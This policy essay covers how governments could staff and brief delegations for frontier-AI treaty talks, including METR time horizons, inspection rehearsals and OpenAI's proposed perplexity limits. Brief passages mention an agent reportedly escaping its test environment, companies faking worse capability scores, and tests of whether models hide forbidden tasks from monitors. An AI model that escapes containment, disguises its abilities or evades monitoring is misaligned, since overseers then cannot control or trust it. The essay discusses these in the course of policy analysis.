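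Companies advise the government too. In May, Bessent said officials were consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI rules and spread them around the world, and he doubted there would be talks if China were ahead. The companies can explain the technology better than anyone in government, but they have strong views about China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. That same month, American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models.

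In Britain the science and technology ministry leads, and ministers settle the position collectively and in private. Because the ministry has its own AI testing institute, test results can reach the people writing the brief without leaving the ministry. In February 2025 the ministry renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. Later that year the prime minister appointed the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as his adviser on AI. No comparable link between the testers and the head of government is visible in Washington.

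Chinese instructions are not public either. The list from Geneva in 2024 suggests that at least five ministries and Communist Party bodies have a say. The foreign ministry handles the UN, where China supports a larger role for all states, while He Lifeng's economic officials have dealt with Washington since 2026. The internet regulator has some technical knowledge, because companies must submit a security assessment before they offer a generative AI service to the public. But it has concentrated on what models tell users, especially about politics, and that knowledge would not help much in talks about biological weapons or loss of control.

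The EU has the most open procedure for a binding agreement. The Commission asks for a mandate, and the member states in the Council authorize it to negotiate, usually with written directives. A committee of national officials then follows the talks. The EU used this procedure from 2022 for the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the Commission signed in September 2024. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to a model and fine a company that refuses. This gives it more legal access than the British institute has, though it began with fewer testing specialists. Because national security remains the responsibility of each member state, a common EU mandate would leave out some of the subjects that the United States and China most want to discuss.

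### How fast a brief ages

The staff changes matter more because AI is advancing quickly. METR measures this progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

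The Montreal negotiations lasted nine months, from December 1986 to September 1987. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours when the talks opened would double two and a half times by the signing, to about 153 hours, or nearly four working weeks. The table applies the same calculation to other periods from earlier negotiations. It also shows the slower rate of one doubling about every seven months, which fitted the models released between 2019 and early 2025.

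| Period | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if it takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, the State Department's usual limit for answering a request for authority | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 9 months, the Montreal negotiations | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months, between the UN panel's annual reports | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months, the two researchers' work on the Wassenaar delegation | 32 times | 5.9 times |

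A delegation that based its early 2025 brief on the best estimate then available would have been wrong about both the pace and the level.

A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean that it can replace an employee for 27 hours. METR (2026) warned in January that its estimates could be off by a factor of about two in either direction. Compared with these estimates, horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, the statistician William Fithian (2026) showed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. This weakens comparisons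 with older models more than it weakens the recent trend, because the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in the timing of the human workers. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10 percent, the horizons would grow between 4.8 and 6.9 times over nine months. The reanalysis did not test whether METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could bias the results.

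The larger limit is that the tasks measure software work, which is easy to score automatically. Companies can train models on work that a computer can check, and models do worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A treaty might address models that help make a pathogen or evade control, and a graph of software tasks does not directly measure progress on either.

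Some parts of a delegation's brief stay relevant much longer than the numbers in it. The Bletchley declaration named cybersecurity and biotechnology as the fields of greatest concern in 2023, and cyberattacks were still the topic American officials wanted to discuss with China in 2026.

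## Staffing and briefing a delegation on frontier AI

Governments could do most of the preparation for treaty talks on frontier AI before anyone called a conference. Ministries could settle disputes among themselves, hire and keep specialists, and rehearse inspections at home. The earlier negotiations provide stronger evidence for some of these steps than for others, and even a well-prepared delegation may not get the treaty it wants.

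In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable AI models may become, as measured by how well a model predicts text. A co-founder of its rival Anthropic published his objections on 4 December. Diplomats could soon have to respond to such a proposal, and they would need a brief on the measure, which most of them have probably never heard of.

### Positions and ratification

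A president or cabinet should settle disputes between ministries before a negotiating round, and approve fallbacks along with the opening position. The options memorandum of June 1987 is a good model, because President Reagan could see where his agencies disagreed and had to choose. Nobody forced a similar choice about the biological weapons protocol, and the American delegation never had an agreed alternative to offer.

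Settling a position early can also weaken it. If Reagan's Cabinet had voted on ozone in November 1986, it would probably have chosen a milder mandate than the one the State Department and the EPA had written. Fallback positions matter too. In 2012 the American delegation knew what it would refuse, and it left the conference even though most of what the delegation feared had already been dropped. There is strong evidence that an open quarrel at home harms a delegation, but much weaker evidence that ending the quarrel produces a better treaty.

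Instructions on AI should also have an expiry date. The length of task that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, so a fallback position written in January may make no sense by October. The instructions could name the test result that would change the position, so the delegation could ask for a new figure without reopening the whole mandate.

Officials should start preparing for ratification before they sign. The United States signed the chemical weapons treaty while its agencies still disagreed about tear gas, and the Senate took more than four years to approve it. At the current rate, AI time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete, would double about fourteen times in that period. Officials could ask legislators in advance which obligations they would reject. They could also put the numbers most likely to change in an annex that the parties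 could revise without a new treaty.

The case for this is moderately strong. Senators had other doubts about that treaty, and consulting a legislature early can limit a delegation's room to negotiate, as Congress's unanimous resolution did before the Dubai conference.

### Testers and company employees

At least one member of the delegation should have personally tested advanced models. That person will notice when a draft sets a threshold for dangerous hacking ability but does not state how many attempts the model gets. The best evidence for this advice is the 2017 rewrite of the controls on intrusion software. After two researchers joined the American delegation, the new wording distinguished reporting a security flaw from selling spyware.

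But the same two researchers achieved much less in 2016, and the UN's expert groups on cyber security did not succeed more often when they had more technical members. A government should expect a tester to improve the wording of a text, not to persuade a rival to accept it. It should also decide beforehand what the tester may not discuss.

Company employees know more than any official about models that nobody outside the company has seen. A delegation could admit them as advisers if they declare their employer, their shares and who is paying for the trip, and withdraw when the delegation decides on a number or method that could favour their company. The ozone treaty's technology panel has similar rules, but the Dubai delegation required only a promise to represent the national interest.

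Recusal may remove the only person in the delegation who understands the subject. The delegation could hear that person's evidence first and then decide without them. Nobody has measured whether such rules change the advice that delegations get, so the case for them rests mostly on common sense and three decades of use by the ozone panel, where some governments still complain of bias.

### Rehearsals at laboratories and data centres

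Countries with AI companies should rehearse verification at home before they propose a text. This recommendation has the best support of these, because the chemical weapons treaty later included a method Britain had tried at its nuclear weapons sites. They should also share the results quickly, which the United States failed to do with its mock inspections of biological sites.

In a rehearsal, the company could declare to inspectors which models it had trained in the past year, how much computing power it had used and what its test results were. The inspectors would try to confirm this from logs, electricity records and interviews, while company staff hid details of training methods. At a data centre, the inspectors would have to work out whether the machines were training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

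The organisers should plant a violation, such as an undeclared training run, which British officials do not seem to have done at their own sites. Even then, if inspectors found the hidden run in five out of five rehearsals, their true success rate could be as low as 55 percent, because a method that works 55 percent of the time will succeed five times in a row about once in twenty attempts. Twenty successes out of twenty would raise that lower limit to 86 percent. Few governments reported more than two trial inspections to the chemical weapons talks, so rehearsals are likely to reveal practical problems long before they can show that inspectors would detect cheating.

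One possible starting point is a plan that Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would check how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These evaluators would be there by invitation, and a company would feel very differently about an inspector from a rival country. But a government could send its own staff along to learn which records an inspector would need.

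### Small delegations at the climate talks

Most governments have nobody who has tested an advanced AI model, and even if they did, they could not send ten people to a negotiation. The UN climate talks are useful for studying how such countries cope because anyone can download the participant lists.

In *Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations*, Klöck and Castro (2022) studied whether small delegations made up for their size by bringing in outsiders, sending veterans, or sending the same people each time. They looked at the 112 countries with populations of 11 million or less, using names and job titles from the participant lists for 54 meetings between 1995 and 2019. Of these meetings, 26 were main conferences and 28 were interim sessions, which are smaller and more technical.

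They measured experience as the average number of earlier meetings attended by the most experienced quarter of the delegation, and continuity as the share of delegates who had been at the previous meeting. They plotted both against the number of government delegates, along with the share of outside experts from universities, consultancies and campaign groups.

The patterns mostly matched expectations for developing countries. The most experienced delegates came from delegations of only a handful of people. At the main conferences, the smallest delegations from developing countries also had the highest continuity on average. The least developed countries and small island states relied most on outside experts, especially in delegations of about ten officials. In richer countries' delegations, outsiders made up no more than about 10 percent on average.

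The smallest delegations varied widely, since a two-person team loses half its knowledge when one member changes jobs. The data also leave out absent countries, which averaged 27 of the 112 at each interim session and 13 at each main conference. Klöck and Castro drew trend lines but did no regression, so they could not separate the effect of size from that of wealth or distance.

The measure of experience, an average over the most experienced quarter of a delegation, can also fall simply because a country brings trainees. Suppose a delegation has one veteran of 20 meetings and three newcomers. The top quarter is the veteran alone, so the delegation scores 20. If eight more newcomers join, the top quarter is three people and the score drops below 7, although the veteran is still there. Some of the apparent advantage of small teams may come from this arithmetic.

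The study measured who came to the talks but did not track whose wording was adopted. Most of the statistical research that Klöck and Castro reviewed has the same limit, because it explains only which countries send large delegations. One such study, of the conferences from 1995 to 2015, found that richer, more populous and more democratic countries tended to send more people, as did oil exporters.

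The evidence on influence is more limited. In a survey published in 2011, two thirds of negotiators from small islands said that missing some conferences had affected their position "a lot", but they were judging their own performance. Research on Saudi Arabia linked its unusual influence partly to a skilful lead negotiator and to continuity in its team. The country's oil and emissions also gave other governments a reason to listen.

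### Advice for small states

A government with one AI specialist should keep that person in the role and send them to every technical session rather than send a large delegation to a summit. Guinea registered 398 delegates for the Paris climate conference in 2015 and two for the next interim session. Mauritius averaged four delegates at the main conferences and one at interim sessions, but it attended all 54 meetings. Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands spent heavily to send the same team each time.

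The evidence that staff continuity improves results is weak, and continuity cannot overcome a dispute between powerful states. Michele Markoff sat in all six UN expert groups on cyber security, and two of them still failed. But continuity costs little, and a government can guard against losing its one specialist by paying for a deputy to attend some sessions.

Small states can also pool their delegates. An observer at one climate conference counted at least 17 meetings held at the same time. A country with two delegates could follow only two of them. Ten such countries could cover all 17, provided they shared notes and agreed in advance on what each delegate could say for the group. Pooling works badly where their interests differ, as they might if one country hosted a large data centre.

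A third option is to borrow delegates. Some countries have sent outside experts as their only representatives to climate sessions, and one researcher called the specialists who assist different countries at different meetings "mercenary negotiators". In AI, many potential volunteers work for companies or for organisations that companies fund. A small state should therefore ask them for the same declarations as company staff and let only its own officials speak for it. If a regional organisation hired the experts, its members, rather than companies, would share the cost of their salaries. The climate convention runs a fund that pays for two delegates per country. A similar fund for the UN's AI dialogue could pay for an official and a technical adviser from each poorer country.

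These arrangements work best alongside a shared expert panel, because a national adviser can ask the panel precise questions and notice when a summary leaves out something important. The ozone talks are good evidence that joint assessments can settle basic facts, though not arguments over money. The UN's new AI panel will help less with unreleased models.

### The November proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, started the discussion on 22 November with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which he published the company's measurements and argued that all developers should use the same metric. He proposed "common limits" that they would promise not to cross until people had made concrete progress in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone was a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning, according to a quotation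 in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong.

On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made the political case for limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people and requiring proof of safeguards before each step up. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Governments would have to negotiate these questions.

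### How perplexity works

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the tokens that actually followed.

Suppose a model gives the next three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. The cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, which is the typical probability per word, and perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better, and a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that companies promise to stay above.

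Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are about −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08. Their average with the sign reversed is about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reached roughly 0.68 to 0.70. If he used natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens.

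The figures are lower than in the example partly because of the text used for testing. Cotra and Denain of METR explained in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI had tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Anthropic used different text, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

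The companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200 on the natural-log scale. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. A minimum allowed loss of 0.80 per token would stop the second company but not the first. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a rule that ignored this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit.

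OpenAI employees quickly replied that this was easy to adjust for, and they were right about the arithmetic. If the passage has 6,000 characters, both models score 0.20 per character. But a delegation whose only adviser came from one of the two companies might not hear about the problem until after it had agreed to a number.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the release of the data and published his company's curve. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

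His main objection was that loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, and that stage now produces large gains. Faisal reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's own version of a capability index that Epoch AI, a research group, maintains. The last two columns below apply limits invented for illustration, a loss floor of 0.88 and a capability score ceiling of 145.

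| Model | Loss | Capability score | Loss limit alone | Either limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 (0.876) | 137 | Stopped | Stopped |

The loss limit alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. This could still make sense, since a model with a low loss might become much stronger after more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thought that loss indicates the least a model can do, but not the most. The capability score also has problems. Epoch AI's public version puts o3 at about 147, two points below Anthropic's figure, so a ceiling of 148 would have allowed o3 under Epoch's version and blocked it under Anthropic's.

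Kaplan also warned that companies could make the number worse without making the model weaker, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post. A crude way would be to lower the three probabilities in the earlier example by a fifth, to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which would raise the model's perplexity from 4 to 5. The model could still rank the words in the same order. An inspector with full access could undo this, but changes made during training would be harder to spot.

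His remaining worry was that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Supporters could answer some of these objections. Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's main objection is strongest against a limit based on perplexity alone, which nobody had quite proposed. Davidmanheim thought most other plausible measures would be easier to game. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a collection of reactions in the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural thing to track and limit. The article agrees that perplexity is useful but estimates that it misses at least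 half the picture. OpenAI had barely improved its pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while its products became far more capable.

### Questions for the negotiator

A negotiator could not get reliable answers to most of the following questions from the companies alone. The government's testers could run many of the checks on models that anyone can download, without waiting for an agreement.

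| Question | Who could answer | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Which text should companies use? | Testing institutes in two or more countries | Score the same downloadable models on the same unpublished text and compare results |
| What is the unit? | Statisticians at an institute, with company staff to explain the tokens | Convert the published figures to loss per character and see whether the ranking changes |
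| Can a company fake a worse score? | Britain's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart | One team disguises a model's ability while another tries to detect it |
| How much can reinforcement learning add? | The companies, METR and Epoch AI | Train copies of one model with little and much reinforcement learning |
| Can people still monitor the model? | Testing institutes and outside evaluators | Ask models to hide a forbidden task and count how often the monitors catch it |
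| Who can legally demand the figures? | Justice ministry lawyers; the EU's AI Office | Request the figures from one company under existing law |
| What would the figures reveal to rivals? | Company security staff and intelligence agencies | Give a shared panel old figures and see what its members can infer |

If companies know the test text in advance, they can train on it and raise their scores without improving their models' general ability. Inspectors could instead take text written after the model finished training to the company's offices and leave with only a single number, the model's score. Because some texts are easier to predict than others, they would also need to score a standard downloadable model on the same text each time for comparison.

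The answer to the legal question depends on the country, since the EU's AI Office has powers that Britain's institute lacks. Altman linked his proposal to an existing White House accord under which companies agreed to develop standards and best practices. A government would need something firmer before promising a foreign power that its companies would respect a limit, because otherwise it might lack the power to keep that promise.

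### A set of instructions

A country with a testing institute, such as Britain, could instruct its delegation to open by proposing that companies report their loss on shared text and a capability score for the finished model, that outside staff confirm both, and that governments set no numerical limit until the institutes have finished the tests. This is less than OpenAI proposed, but it would commit companies to disclosure before anyone had settled on a limit.

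If other governments insisted on an immediate limit, the delegation could accept a temporary one triggered by either measure, with a review after six months. Its last fallback would be confidential reports to a shared expert panel. It would refuse a cap on pretraining alone, for the reasons Kaplan gives, and any limit that only the companies checked. It would have to consult its capital if another government proposed a different measure, such as a limit on computing power.

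Officials could draft such instructions in a week. Most of the time would go on clearance, because a business ministry would worry about competitiveness, a defence ministry about what inspectors might see, and an intelligence agency about whether a foreign government would cheat. A cabinet should settle these disputes before the delegation leaves.

### Compute caps, waiting periods and outside checks

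A delegation should expect to hear about alternatives to the perplexity limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, preferred caps on computing power, followed by mandatory delays before companies use new models. He argued that limiting individual models lets companies keep improving their methods, so progress could resume suddenly when the limits ended.

A cap on computing appeals to negotiators because inspectors can count machines and measure electricity. But Kaplan repeated a colleague's disclosure that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, had set the same threshold for reporting training runs. A treaty with a similar threshold would not have covered those models.

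Kaplan wanted three measurements besides loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI was speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check them. He also saw a role for a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies wait a set number of days before using their most advanced new models for AI research. An auditor could verify this only by checking internal records of who used the model and for what, so a waiting period would also need a rehearsal.

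Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Two companies have slowed their own work voluntarily, but no outsider could have enforced those decisions. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in November.

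*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues that AI's share of the work of building new models, and people's ability to monitor them, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Both would be hard to put in a treaty. Companies would have to agree on what counts as a model doing research, and their definitions would probably differ as much as their definitions of a token do.

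### Secrecy, rivalry and speed

The most serious objection to using the older treaties as guides to AI concerns secrecy. In the British trials, hosts could cover a warhead and still show that a room contained no nerve gas, because inspectors could get the evidence without seeing the secret. In an AI company, the evidence is often itself the secret. Pachocki admitted that publishing the losses of OpenAI's models gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and inspectors would need those figures to enforce a limit on loss. They might not need to see the training methods behind them, though.

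Companies have also revealed more than once seemed likely. Anthropic published its own curve within two weeks of OpenAI's. But a negotiator can learn little from this about companies in China, or about a government training a model in secret.

Rivalry was also severe in the chemical weapons talks, and the Soviet Union and the United States eventually accepted inspections of each other's bases, but their generals were giving up a weapon of declining value. The ozone comparison is weaker still, because DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs, while an AI company that stops at a limit has no obvious substitute to sell. OpenAI itself argued for shared rules on the grounds that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. In 1987 the threat of court-ordered rules helped push American agencies toward an ozone treaty. No court or legislature yet poses a comparable threat to AI companies, though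 plaintiffs and legislators are trying to create one through several lawsuits and bills.

The pace of frontier AI would disrupt a traditional timetable more than anything else. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A company at GPT-4.5's level of 0.876 would need eight years to reach Pachocki's 0.70 at the old rate, but a little over thirteen months at the new one. Some of the change may be an artefact of the measurements, since OpenAI acknowledged that its test sample was small. Even so, the Wassenaar members took four years to repair a few paragraphs about intrusion software, and a delegation that relied on the eight-year estimate would have arrived with an outdated brief.

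The objection is much weaker against the advice about ministries and staffing, because officials still have to agree on a position and better models don't make that any faster. If anything, how fast AI is advancing strengthens the case for running the tests and settling the agency disputes now, since a government that waits for an invitation to negotiate may have only a few weeks to do both.
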